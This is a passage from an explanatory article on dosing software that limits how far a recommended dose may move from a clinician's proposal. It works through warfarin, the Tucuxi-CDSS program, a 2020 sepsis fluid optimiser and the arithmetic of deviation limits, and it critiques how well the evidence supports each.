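# Dosing software that starts from the clinician's own dose and limits how far it may move

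## Background: where a clinician's judgement can enter a dosing calculation

Dosing software recommends how many milligrams of a drug, units of insulin, litres of fluid or grays of radiation an individual patient should receive. Hospitals already use it, mostly for antibiotics. In *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software*, a 2026 survey of 190 clinicians, 65% reported using the most common type in practice. Three quarters of the respondents were pharmacists and the survey reached them through professional organisations, so the share of ordinary prescribers who use it is probably lower.

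A clinician usually stays responsible for the prescription, but their judgement can enter the calculation at different points. The clinician can provide a dose or a range of doses before the software runs, or sign off on its recommendation afterwards. Clinical judgement can also enter years earlier, through the records from which the software learned. The choice affects how much harm a wrong recommendation can do and how much a right one can help.

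### A dose is a number on a scale

A dose is a quantity, so a dosing error has a size and a direction. Ten per cent too much of a drug may do nothing where double the amount kills, and too little harms the patient in a different way from too much. A designer can therefore limit a dosing error by limiting how far the software may move the dose. A diagnosis is usually a category, such as tumour or no tumour, so this kind of limit has no real counterpart there.

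The right dose is also harder to identify afterwards, because a medical record shows only the dose the patient received and what followed. A patient who recovered might have recovered sooner on a different dose, such as one a third higher.

Warfarin, a tablet that slows blood clotting, is a familiar example. Doctors prescribe it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form and cause strokes. Too little warfarin leaves patients at risk of stroke, and too much causes bleeding. The therapeutic window is the range of doses high enough to work and low enough to be safe. Doctors find it with a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), which rises as the blood takes longer to clot. In the US drug label, A-S Medication Solutions' *WARFARIN SODIUM tablets* (2025), the target INR for most of these patients is 2.5, within a range of 2.0 to 3.0. Above 4.0,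 most patients appear to get no further benefit and have a higher risk of bleeding.

The target INR range is narrow, but the daily warfarin dose needed to reach it varies widely. The label gives typical maintenance doses of 2 to 10 mg, and only 0.5 to 2 mg for some combinations of variants in two genes. The target range can also depend on age. The *2025 Thai guideline for the diagnosis and management of atrial fibrillation* cites a Thai study that put the ideal INR at 2.0 to 2.99 below the age of 70 and 1.5 to 2.99 from 70 onwards. So doctors find the dose by trying one, testing the blood and adjusting. In *Comparison of Two Different Techniques Of Warfarin Dosing Determination*, which covered 47 patients, the stable doses ranged from 2 to 11 mg a day and took 7.2 months on average to find. A stable warfarin dose is about as close as this field comes to a known correct answer. Doctors can't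 make such a series of corrections for a patient with sepsis who needs fluid within hours.

### Prediction, then search

Most dosing software has two parts. A model predicts how each possible dose would affect the patient, and an optimiser searches for the dose with the best predicted result.

Rigamonti, Pétermann and colleagues (2026), in *System Architecture and Operational Principles for a Configurable Clinical Decision Support System*, describe an open-source program, Tucuxi-CDSS, in which both parts are easy to see. The model starts from the way a typical patient absorbs and clears the drug, then adjusts that picture to the patient's own blood samples. (Pharmacologists call this Bayesian dosing.) The program first predicts the blood level if nothing changes, and then the level under each permitted combination of dose and interval. It discards every combination whose predicted level falls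 outside the therapeutic range and scores the rest:

$$\text{score} = 1-\frac{(\log C_{\text{predicted}}-\log C_{\text{target}})^2}{(0.5\log C_{\text{upper}}-0.5\log C_{\text{lower}})^2}$$

Here C is the level of the drug in the blood, and the upper and lower values are the edges of the range. A prediction exactly on target scores 1, and the score falls as the prediction moves away from the target. Because of the logarithms, a level at half the target lowers the score as much as a level at double the target.

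The developers give the example of an invented patient on imatinib, a cancer drug, with a target level of 1,000 micrograms per litre and a range of 750 to 1,500. The patient takes 450 mg once a day, and their level is well below the range. The program recommends 400 mg every twelve hours, which has a predicted level of about 1,068 and scores 0.96 by the formula. A regimen with a predicted level of 1,400 would also be within the range but would score only 0.06.

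The scoring formula records people's decision about what counts as a good result, not a discovery about the patient. If the formula is poor, an optimiser will choose the wrong dose even when its predictions are excellent.

Many treatments need a sequence of doses, each of which changes the patient who receives the next. Reinforcement learning learns a rule for the whole sequence. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the patient's present condition as the "state" and the dose, with its timing, as the "action". After each action the program receives a "reward", a number that is high when the patient does well and low when the patient is harmed. By trial and error it learns which action in each state brings the largest total reward over time, so it may accept a worse result today for a better one next month. Teplytska, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in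 *Machine Learning Methods for Precision Dosing in Anticancer Drug Therapy*, found the method in 12 of 17 studies of cancer drug dosing, many of them on simulated patients. Gong and colleagues' review, two years later, still describes training and validation as largely virtual. Developers do not let a program learn by trial and error on real patients, so it learns from simulations or old records.

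### Where the clinician comes in

Suppose a doctor plans to give a warfarin patient 4 mg a day and enters that dose before seeing any output. This is the clinician's proposal, written h. Without a limit, the software would choose 7 mg, the model's dose, written m. The designer has set a deviation limit, b, of 1 mg. The software may then recommend any dose r for which |r − h| ≤ b, here 3 to 5 mg, and if the predicted benefit rises steadily towards 7 mg, it will recommend 5 mg. An optimiser for sepsis fluids follows this pattern. The software measures deviation from a reference dose. In the warfarin example this is the doctor's own proposal, but a designer could instead use the standard dose, past practice, or a dose already known to be safe. The proposal can also serve as a default, which the software keeps unless there is strong enough evidence for another dose.

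A clinician can instead set a permitted range. For example, a doctor treating an infection in a patient with weak kidneys allows 500 to 750 mg of an antibiotic, and the software picks 650 mg. Unlike a single number, a range conveys how unsure the doctor is and whether the danger lies in too high or too low a dose. A doctor worried about the kidneys can lower the top of the range without changing the bottom.

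In some designs the judgement comes from doctors who never meet the patient. Suppose a hospital trains a model to imitate its old insulin orders, and its doctors have habitually given elderly patients a little less. The model will recommend less for them too, whether or not the habit was sound. If the designer then limits how far a dose may move from past practice, the allowed range will be centred on the habitual dose.

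Confirmation is the most familiar arrangement. For example, the software displays 18 units of insulin, but the doctor knows that the patient has stopped eating and prescribes 10. The final dose, which the patient receives after both software and clinician have acted, is 10 units. Trials of insulin software have used this arrangement. Its drawback for research is that the doctor may never have formed an independent number. Without a recorded h, nobody can tell afterwards whether, or how far, the software moved the dose.

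Real systems mix these arrangements. With Tucuxi-CDSS, the hospital's own settings determine the therapeutic range, and the clinician makes the final decision.

### What the evidence can show

The cheapest way to test a dosing rule is retrospective evaluation, which uses old records to estimate what the rule would have achieved. The usual method gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to give the dose the rule would have given. For example, if doctors gave 5 mg to 90 of 100 similar patients and 7 mg to the other 10, and the new rule would give everyone 7 mg, the estimate rests on those 10 patients, each counted ten times. With five such choices in a row, only about one record in 100,000 matches the rule throughout.

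Researchers measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) cites an earlier study with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 intensive-care admissions. In its own test on 500 patients, the effective sample size was 1 for a rule that picked treatments at random and 500 for the clinicians' own behaviour. Other things being equal, researchers can learn more from the records about a rule that stays closer to past practice. But *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) points out that doctors who follow the same guidelines leave little variation to learn from.

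More matching records would not fix the other weakness, which is that doctors choose doses for reasons. Nelson, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Out-of-range INR values and outcomes among new warfarin patients*, followed 34,346 US veterans with atrial fibrillation. As expected, strokes were more common when the INR was below 2 (10.3 per 100 patient-years) than when it was in range (1.3). But major bleeding, which warfarin causes, was also most common at low INR, at 4.6 per 100 patient-years, compared with 1.6 in range and 2.6 above 3. A program that took these figures at face value would raise the dose to prevent bleeding. The researchers suggested that doctors had cut the dose after a bleed. Their method estimated the INR between two blood tests with a straight line, so a low reading after the bleed could pull down the estimate for the day of the bleed. They left open the possibility that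 the effect was real.

Confounding occurs when something that influenced the treatment is also tied to the outcome. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which draws on a registry of 129,000 stroke patients, describes a form specific to reinforcement learning. If the program's reward is an outcome from the records, it may already reflect the doctors' reasons for treating, which are often missing from the chart. One partial remedy, described in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to assume a maximum strength for the hidden factors and calculate the range of results they could produce. A narrow range is reassuring if the assumed maximum is right.

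Retrospective work is still useful. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) treats it as an early result and "not a failed version of a clinical trial". It can reveal promising patterns and eliminate rules that the data hardly support before any patient is exposed to them.

With simulated patients, researchers can see what a different dose would have done. A virtual patient is a set of equations, so a researcher can give the same one 4 mg and then 7 mg and compare the results, or test doses that no ethics committee would allow. Gong and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning program for infliximab, a drug for Crohn's disease, that brought 92.9% of virtual patients to the target blood level by the fourth infusion. This shows that the program can reach the target in patients who follow the equations, but it is weaker evidence for children whose bodies don't.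 The test is even easier when the software uses the same equations as the virtual patients.

A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to the new way of dosing or the old, so the doctors' reasons no longer decide who gets which. It also tests the whole arrangement, including what clinicians do with the advice. If it finds no benefit, the recommended doses may have been no better or the doctors may have ignored them, and finding out which requires a record of both the advice and what the doctors did. Small differences are also hard to detect in a trial. In *Genotype-guided versus traditional clinical dosing of warfarin in patients of Asian ancestry*, a 2018 trial, patients whose doctors used genetic information spent 60.0% of the time in the therapeutic range (an INR of 1.9 to 3.1), against 57.1% with traditional dosing. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.6 points worse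 to 8.4 points better. With the usual range of 2.0 to 3.0, the gap grew to 5.4 points but was still not statistically significant. Time in range is also only a proxy for strokes and bleeds, the outcomes patients care about.

Trials and reports of routine use are scarce compared with retrospective studies. In *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice*, Alghamdi (2026) read 60 articles in full and found 15 that documented the use of Bayesian dosing software in routine care, 11 of them for the antibiotic vancomycin. Most of the rejected articles were retrospective comparisons.

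### Over-reliance and its opposite

Over-reliance means following a recommendation that one should have rejected on the basis of one's own judgement or the evidence. The opposite error is to reject advice that would have helped. The imatinib software shows the harm each error can do. Rigamonti and colleagues report testing it against a human expert in drug monitoring on 60 virtual patients, with errors deliberately planted in the data. The software brought 55% of the patients to the target level and the expert 37%. But the software also pushed four patients who had been in range out of it, which the expert never did. In each case the program's checks had missed a corrupted entry, so the optimiser used a false number. A doctor who signed those four recommendations despite signs that the data were wrong would have been over-relying on the software.

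A doctor who rejected every suggested change would have left most of the virtual patients badly treated, since only 22% were in range at the start. According to the developers, the four displaced patients stayed within levels that people generally tolerate. On these figures, too much caution could easily have done more harm than too much trust, though results from virtual patients cannot establish how often real doctors make either mistake.

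The acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians prescribe unchanged, does not distinguish the two errors. If 20 of 100 recommendations are wrong, a doctor who accepts only the 80 good ones has the same 80% acceptance rate as a doctor who accepts all 20 bad ones and 60 of the good ones. Because a dose is a number, a doctor can also move part of the way towards a recommendation, such as from 4 mg to 5 mg when the software recommends 7 mg, but the acceptance rate counts this as a plain refusal.

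## An optimiser for sepsis fluids that starts from the doctor's order

*Optimal sepsis patient treatment using human-in-the-loop artificial intelligence* (Gupta, Lash and Nachimuthu, 2020) describes a program that takes a doctor's fluid order for a patient with sepsis and adjusts it, but only within a fixed distance of the original order. The paper is the most direct statement of this approach, and its mathematics is simple enough to work through by hand. Its main claim, a 22% reduction in mortality, is much less certain.

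In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors give fluid through a vein to restore it. Too little fluid leaves the organs short of oxygen, and too much is also harmful. The guidelines that Gupta and colleagues cite recommend 30 ml per kilogram of body weight within three hours (2.4 litres for someone who weighs 80 kg), adjusted to the patient's vital signs. Specialists still disagree about the amount. *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* (Peake, Macdonald and Howe, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared larger volumes of fluid with smaller volumes and earlier blood-pressure drugs, and started from the premise that the best approach was unknown.

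Gupta and colleagues were thinking mainly of junior doctors, who often start treatment before a senior colleague can review it. They cite a study in which most junior doctors prescribed the wrong amount of fluid and failed to adjust it for body weight. They believe a doctor's order is roughly right and that software can refine it.

### Running a classifier backwards

A classifier takes a patient's data and returns the probability of an outcome, here death. Inverse classification keeps the classifier fixed and searches for changes to the data that would lower that probability. In *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers* (2016), Lash and colleagues had already described a version that limits the changes. Researchers have applied the technique to problems including heart disease and students' grades.

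The method treats a patient's age and sex as unchangeable. The fluids are directly changeable, because the doctor decides how much of each to give. Blood pressure, heart rate and blood test results are indirectly changeable, because they respond to the fluids but the doctor can't set them directly.

The program therefore needs two models. The classifier, f, estimates the probability of death from all of these features. The estimator, H, predicts the indirectly changeable features from the fluids, age and sex. When the search tries an extra half litre of saline, H predicts the blood pressure that would go with it, and f uses both to estimate the risk. Without H, f would combine the new amount of fluid with the old blood pressure.

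The classifier first calculates a score, g, and then converts it to a probability:

$$f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

In logistic regression, g is a constant plus the sum of the features, each multiplied by its own coefficient. A neural network can compute a more flexible g, in which the effect of one fluid depends on the amount of another or on the patient's age.

### The problem and the search

Let u stand for the patient's unchangeable features, h for the doctor's amounts of the various fluids and r for the recommended amounts. The program looks for the r that solves

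$$\min_{r}\; f\big(u,\,H(u,r),\,r\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j |r_j-h_j|\le b,\qquad 0\le r_j\le 1$$

The program rescales each fluid so that 0 is the smallest amount in the data and 1 the largest. The bounds on r therefore rule out negative amounts and amounts larger than any on record. The deviation limit b (the paper calls it a budget) applies to the summed sizes of the changes, so raising one fluid by 0.06 and lowering another by 0.04 uses up a limit of 0.10. Swapping one fluid for another counts twice, once for the decrease and once for the increase. The program does not separately limit the total volume.

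*Inverse Classification with Limited Budget and Maximum Number of Perturbed Samples* (2020) notes that this kind of search tends to produce unrealistic changes without some limit. Older versions of the method allowed finer control than the sepsis program does. The 2016 framework gave each feature its own lowest and highest value, and *Generalized Inverse Classification* (2016) measured changes with a cost function chosen by the designer. A hospital could use these to penalise an extra litre more than a litre withheld, or to cap the fluid for a patient with a weak heart. Gupta and colleagues give every fluid the same bounds and every change the same cost, and mention learning the costs from data as future work.

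To find the answer they use projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. Set r to the doctor's amounts. H predicts the vital signs and test results, and f predicts the risk of death.
2. Calculate the gradient, which is how fast the predicted risk would change with a small increase in each fluid. This includes the effect that runs through H.
3. Move every fluid a little in the direction that lowers the risk, further where the slope is steeper.
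4. If the new amounts break the limit or the bounds, replace them with the nearest permitted amounts. This is the projection.
5. Predict the risk again, and stop once a step lowers it by no more than 0.01% of its previous value, or after a maximum number of steps.

In symbols, each step is

$$r^{(t+1)}=\Pi\big(r^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla f(r^{(t)})\big)$$

where η sets the size of the step and Π is the projection. With a neural network the predicted risk can have several low points, so the search may stop at a good dose near the doctor's and miss a better one that the limit also permits.

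### A worked example with two fluids

Suppose a doctor has ordered normal saline at 0.40 on the scaled range and lactated Ringer's, another salt solution, at 0.20. The deviation limit is 0.10. For simplicity, leave out H and let f be a logistic regression with invented coefficients of +0.5 for saline and −2 for Ringer's. Everything else about the patient adds −1.066 to the score. Then

$$g=-1.066+0.5(0.40)-2(0.20)=-1.266$$

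and the predicted risk of death is 22.0%.

The gradient for each fluid is its coefficient multiplied by f(1 − f), which gives 0.086 for saline and −0.343 for Ringer's. With a step size of 0.2, the search goes like this:

| | Saline | Ringer's | Total change | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 | 22.0% |
| After step 1 | 0.383 | 0.269 | 0.086 | 19.6% |
| After step 2 | 0.399 | 0.299 | 0.100 | 18.8% |
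| After step 3 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 18.8% |

In the first step, the program lowers saline and raises Ringer's, and the total change stays within the limit. The second step would bring the total change to 0.165, which is over the limit, so the projection shrinks each change by 0.032. This leaves almost no change in saline. The third step removes what remains, and the change in Ringer's then uses the whole limit.

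This is the best use of the limit, because each added unit of Ringer's lowers the score by 2, while each unit of saline withheld lowers it by only 0.5. If the program used the whole limit to withhold saline, the risk would be 21.1%, and with an even split between the two fluids it would be 19.9%.

A patient's age or severity of illness changes the starting risk, but a unit of Ringer's still affects risk four times as much as a unit of saline. So an 85-year-old and a 25-year-old would both receive 0.10 more Ringer's. The program changes the saline dose only when Ringer's reaches its upper bound, so a patient whose Ringer's dose is already 0.95 would receive 0.05 more Ringer's and 0.05 less saline. Adding a linear H doesn't change this pattern, because it only alters the coefficients. A purely linear model therefore pushes everyone's dose in the same direction, and the recommendations differ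 only because the doctors' orders did. Tailoring the adjustment to each patient requires a non-linear f or H.

### What b means in litres

The rescaling makes b hard to interpret. Suppose the amounts of saline in the data run from zero to 5 litres. A limit of 0.10 then allows a change of half a litre. If the hospital adds one patient who received 10 litres, the same limit allows a change of a whole litre for every patient. If the amounts of Ringer's run from zero to 2 litres, a limit of 0.10 allows a change of only 200 ml. The same b can therefore allow different volumes for different fluids and hospitals. The paper gives no volumes for any fluid, so a reader can't convert its limits into litres. The code is public, so someone with access to the data probably could.

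A typing error in the records could also stretch the scale. The paper's summary of its clinical measurements suggests this is a real danger, because it includes a blood pH of 53.5, when a normal value is about 7.4. It also lists a maximum of 141.9 mg/dl for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, although three quarters of the patients were at 2.0 or below. After rescaling, those patients occupy the bottom 1.3% of the range. A similar error in the fluid records would let a small b permit a very large dose. A designer could avoid this by stating the limit in litres or in millilitres per kilogram.

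### The test on old records

Gupta and colleagues tested the program on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. They found 1,122 adult visits with a diagnosis of sepsis, of which 244 (22%) ended in death. They used 80% of the visits to train the models and 10% to choose between them. They reported results on the last 10%, which is about 112 visits and roughly two dozen deaths.

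The candidates for f were logistic regression and small neural networks. A selection procedure first dropped features that did not improve prediction, leaving five of nine fluids and 20 of 27 vital signs and test results. The best classifier, a network with three hidden nodes, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.88. This means that, given a randomly chosen patient who died and another who survived, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who died 88% of the time.

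The selection procedure also dropped body weight, so the program does not adjust fluids for it. Yet the authors had justified the program partly by junior doctors' failure to make that adjustment.

The best model for H was a network with ten hidden nodes. Its mean squared error on the rescaled measurements was 0.015, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of each measurement's range. This is an average over many measurements, but it is not small, given that half of the patients had an average systolic blood pressure within a band covering only 9% of that measurement's range.

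The researchers then ran the optimiser with limits from 0.1 to 1.0. The average predicted risk of death was 46% with the doctors' amounts and fell as the limit grew, reaching 37% at b = 1.0. If the search works properly, the predicted risk can't rise as the limit grows, because every dose allowed at a limit of 0.3 is also allowed at 0.4. The curve is therefore no evidence that larger changes are safe.

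The headline result comes from b = 1.0, the loosest limit tested. This limit lets the program raise one fluid from nothing to the largest amount in the data, which is hard to describe as staying close to the doctor's order. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* argues that the further a treatment rule moves from past practice, the more of it remains untested.

The recommendations are odd. On average, the program raised three solutions that contain dextrose, a sugar, and lowered normal saline and lactated Ringer's. The largest increase highlighted in the paper was in D5LR, which is lactated Ringer's with 5% dextrose. At b = 0.3, the average increase was 0.15 for patients whom the model expected to die and 0.17 for the rest. At b = 0.9, the increases were 0.47 and 0.51. D5LR therefore used between 50% and 57% of the limit in both groups at both settings. The neural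 networks could have tailored the fluids to the patient, but these averages look much like the linear example.

The authors defend the cut in Ringer's with a 1995 study by Huang and colleagues, which they say linked Ringer's to kidney failure. But according to *Fluid management in major burn injuries*, the study linked kidney failure and death to hypertonic sodium solutions, which are much saltier than blood, and used Ringer's as the comparison. Even if Ringer's did damage the kidneys, replacing it with Ringer's plus sugar would be strange. Confounding seems a more likely explanation for the pattern. Doctors may give dextrose (sugar) solutions to patients who are stable but not yet eating, and such patients would survive more often whichever fluid they received.

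### The 22% is relative, and it is a prediction

The fall from 46% to 37% is 9 percentage points, so the 22% reduction in mortality is relative. Dividing 9 by 46 gives about 20%, but the published figure averages each patient's own percentage reduction, which can give a different number. The paper reports the result inconsistently, with 23% in the discussion and a 22% relative improvement in survival in the conclusion. Predicted survival rose from 54% to 63%, a relative improvement of 17%.

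A bigger problem is that the model predicted that 46% of patients would die on their doctors' treatment, but only about 22% did. Even the lower predicted risk of 37% is far above the real death rate. The predicted probabilities are clearly too high, so nobody can convert the 9-point difference into a number of lives. The AUC of 0.88 does not reflect this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Doubling every patient's predicted risk, for example from 20% to 40% or from 5% to 10%, would leave the AUC unchanged.

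No patient received the recommended fluids. The classifier used to choose the doses also estimated their benefit, which biases the estimate in the optimiser's favour even when the classifier's errors are random. Suppose two doses carry the same true risk of 20%, and the classifier's prediction for each is independently 4 points too high or too low, with equal probability. Three times out of four, it will predict 16% for at least one dose, and the optimiser will choose a dose with that prediction. The average predicted risk of the chosen dose is then 18%, two points below the true risk, even though neither dose is better than the other. With five fluids and a continuous range of doses, an optimiser has many more chances to choose a dose whose risk the classifier underestimates.

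Gupta and colleagues call their result significantly better than the 1.8 to 3.6% improvement in an earlier reinforcement-learning study by Raghu and colleagues. That study also adjusted vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels, and it estimated the benefit differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of which program would save more patients. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out vasopressors and antibiotics is an important limitation.

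### The inputs are not a doctor's proposal and a patient's condition

The published algorithm starts from only the doctor's amounts and the patient's age and sex. H then generates all 20 vital signs and test results. The patient's real measurements never enter the calculation, although the paper describes the recommendation as tailored to each patient's physiology. Two men of 70 with the same fluid order would receive the same recommendation, even if one had normal blood pressure and the other was in shock.

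This makes the doctor more important to the design than the authors claim. The doctor has seen the patient, and the patient's condition can influence the recommendation only through the doctor's fluid order. The 0.88 also appears to describe a classifier that has real measurements, which the optimiser does not have. This may partly explain why the predicted risk was so far from the real one.

The program could fix this fairly simply by adding only the change that H predicts to the patient's measured blood pressure. For example, if the measured pressure is 85 and H predicts 108 under the doctor's order and 111 under the new one, the program would use 88.

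Recent models can have a related weakness. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) audited the sepsis model MedDT and concluded that it relied on correlations with doctors' past actions. The researchers then tested MedDT and their own design, which relied more on physiology, on records from a newer database without retraining. MedDT scored 0.10 on their measure of sensitivity to these correlations, and their design scored 0.01.

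The researchers in the 2020 study averaged every measurement and every fluid over the patient's whole visit, and used the average fluid amounts as the "doctor's recommendation". No doctor proposed those amounts in advance, and they may reflect the decisions of more than one doctor.

Averaging removes the timing, which matters a great deal in sepsis. A patient who received 4 litres on the first day and nothing for the next nine could have the same average as one who received 400 ml every day. The averages also run to the end of the stay, so for patients who died they include test results from their last hours, which probably makes death easier to predict. A doctor choosing the first litre has none of this information. The authors planned to model the sequence of treatment in later work, but the published results can't show how the program would perform at the bedside.

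### Does starting from the doctor help?

To test the value of the doctor's input, Gupta and colleagues also ran the program from random starting amounts, drawing each fluid from 0 to 0.1, a range they called cautious. Starting from the doctors' amounts led to a lower predicted risk than starting from random ones, and the gap narrowed as the limit loosened. They concluded that this shows the importance of the human in the loop.

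The two-fluid example shows the same pattern. For the same patient, starting from 0.05 of each fluid with a limit of 0.10 lowers the predicted risk to 20.7%, compared with 18.8% when starting from the doctor's order. With a limit of 1.2, both starting points lead to the same dose (no saline and the maximum of Ringer's) and the same risk of 4.5%. The doctor's order does better under the tight limit only because it starts with more Ringer's, and it would do just as well if the doctor had chosen that amount out of habit.

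A random start close to zero is also a weak baseline, since it means giving a patient with sepsis almost no fluid. The guideline dose or the average amount for similar patients would have been a fairer comparison. If the doctors' orders carry useful information about the individual, they should also work better as starting points than orders randomly reassigned from other doctors' patients.

Even a win against these opponents would not show whether starting from the doctor's order helps patients. Searching near that order can at best match the lowest predicted risk found by searching the whole range of doses. The doctor's order helps when the model is wrong, by keeping the recommendation away from a dose that has a low predicted risk but harms the patient. But this experiment used the same classifier to judge the results, so it would count that correction as a loss. The claim that the program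 can overcome a faulty order has the same weakness, because the experiment also used the classifier to identify faulty orders.

The paper says the design "ensures that medical practitioners can trust the provided recommendations". No doctor used the program in the study, and the researchers did not measure trust. A doctor might well prefer software that stays near the original order, but that is still a hypothesis.

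### Should experienced doctors get a smaller b?

Gupta and colleagues suggest setting b separately for each doctor before the program goes into use, and expect it can be smaller for more experienced doctors. This is reasonable if experienced doctors start closer to the right dose. It also gives the software the most influence over the doctors who are least able to recognise a bad recommendation.

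Suppose the right amount of fluid for a patient is 2.0 litres. A senior doctor proposes 1.9 litres, with a limit of 0.2 litres, and a junior doctor proposes 1.6 litres, with a limit of 1.0 litre. If the model's dose is 2.0 litres, both patients receive the right amount, and the junior doctor's patient gains more. If the model wrongly gives 3.5 litres, the limits hold the recommendations to 2.1 and 2.6 litres. The junior doctor's dose was 0.4 litres too low, and the software's recommendation is 0.6 litres too high.

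So experience alone can't determine the limit. It should depend on how large the doctor's errors are compared with the model's, and in which patients. To measure this, a hospital would need the doses each doctor proposed before seeing any output, and some way of knowing the right dose. The proposals are easy enough to collect, although MIMIC-III does not contain them, but knowing the right dose is the unsolved problem in sepsis. The study did not vary b by doctor, so the advice remains untested.

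### Later work

No clinical trial of this program appears to have followed. Most later sepsis models use other approaches. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, divides the field into forecasting how much fluid a patient will need, estimating whether the patient will respond to it, and learning treatment rules from data. It has no category for software that starts from a doctor's order.

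This work still uses doctors' decisions, but usually in a different role. *A reinforcement learning-guided interpretable method for postoperative sepsis prediction* mentions a treatment model "with embedded human expertise". *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a program that chooses among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and reports how often it agrees with the clinician. That comparison evaluates the finished program but does not limit what it may recommend.

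The closest recent counterpart on fluids is *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026), a study of 8,039 emergency-department visits for sepsis at two hospitals. Its program predicts the risk of death with less than 2 litres of fluid in the first six hours and with 2 litres or more, then recommends the option with the lower risk, without considering the doctor's own plan. This fixes two faults of the 2020 study, because the choice has a definite volume and is made at a definite time.

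The researchers used a model to estimate that mortality would have fallen from 7.1% to 4.3% if everyone had received the recommended treatment, a relative reduction of 40%. Among the 1,608 patients in the validation group, 5.5% of those whose treatment happened to match the recommendation died, compared with 9.1% of the others. Confounding could explain both results. Randomised trials have found no difference in outcomes between generous and restrictive fluids. Some patients may benefit from more fluid and others from less, so that the effects cancel out, in which case a program that could tell them apart would be valuable. But the trials would also have found no difference if the choice mattered little to anyone.

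Other projects have larger datasets but also rely on retrospective evidence. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* reports on a reinforcement-learning model for timing vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, with data from 14,453 patients at 232 US hospitals. The data are from old records, not from a trial as the title might suggest. Even the language-model treatment rules in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, from November 2026, are supported only by retrospective estimates.

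The AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system from Imperial College London, has come closer to clinical use. When the first results came out in 2018, Wighton reported in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system had learned from the records of about 100,000 intensive-care patients. The team then planned a "passive evaluation", described in the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, in which the system would run in working hospitals without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. This kind of test can show whether the software copes with live data and how far its doses differ from the doctors', but not whether patients would do better.

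The next stage was a non-randomised feasibility study. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants, with experienced intensive-care doctors evaluating the system in real time. A copy of the registry record, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), gives a planned completion date of June 2023, but the record was last updated in February 2023 and lists the study's status as "unknown".

Retrospective results can at least show where a limit or a doctor's veto might matter most. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a system's recommendations for 6,928 past patients. They estimated that the advice was better overall than the doctors' original decisions, but that it performed significantly worse in complex cases.

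## What a deviation limit does to safety and to measurable benefit

The sepsis program spread one limit over several fluids. With a single drug the arithmetic is simpler, and it shows how much protection a deviation limit gives and what it costs. As before, h is the clinician's proposal, m the model's dose and b the deviation limit. The clipped rule recommends m if it lies within b of h, and otherwise the nearer edge of that band:

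$$r=\begin{cases}h-b & \text{if } m<h-b\\ m & \text{if } |m-h|\le b\\ h+b & \text{if } m>h+b\end{cases}$$

Assume for now that the clinician accepts the recommendation, so that r is also the final dose.

### The same limit applies to harm and to benefit

Suppose that one unit more or less of the drug never changes the patient's outcome by more than L. The clipped rule moves the dose by at most b, so

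$$|\text{loss}(r)-\text{loss}(h)|\le L\,|r-h|\le Lb$$

where the loss is any measure of how badly the patient does. Compared with the clinician's proposal, the software can neither harm nor help by more than L times b. If one unit of insulin changes a patient's blood glucose by at most 2 mmol/l, a limit of 2 units keeps the software's effect within 4 mmol/l in either direction.

The bound does not depend on m, so a hospital can use it without knowing how often the model is wrong. It does require a value of L that holds even where the outcome is most sensitive to the dose. *Beyond Black-Box Advice* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2023) assumes this condition, called Lipschitz continuity, in its theorems about a more general version of the clipped rule. The condition nearly fails for some patients. If a patient's glucose is just above the level at which they would lose consciousness, one more unit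 of insulin could turn a good outcome into an emergency.

For example, a clinician proposes 20 units and the model's dose is 30. The miss is measured by squared error, in which a large miss counts much more heavily than a small one.

| Deviation limit | Final dose | Loss if 30 was right | Loss if 18 was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change allowed | 20 | 100 | 4 |
| 10% | 22 | 64 | 16 |
| 20% | 24 | 36 | 36 |
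| No limit | 30 | 0 | 144 |

With a 10% limit, a correct model lowers the loss from 100 to 64. A wrong model raises it from 4 to 16, compared with 144 without the limit. Doubling the limit to 20% increases the possible gain from 36 to 64 and the possible harm from 12 to 32.

If 30 and 18 are the only possibilities, a 10% limit lowers the expected loss whenever the model has more than a 25% chance of being right. That chance must be above 33% with a 20% limit and above 58% with no limit, so a tight limit can make a fairly unreliable model worth using.

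This is because under squared error, the first part of a correction reduces the loss the most. If the clinician's dose is too low by e and the software raises it by d, the loss falls by 2de − d². In the example, the first 2 of the 10 missing units give 36% of the possible improvement. A therapeutic window can reverse this. If no dose below 28 units works, raising the dose from 20 to 22 doesn't help, and the limit removes the entire benefit.

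### When the clinician's number is the mistake

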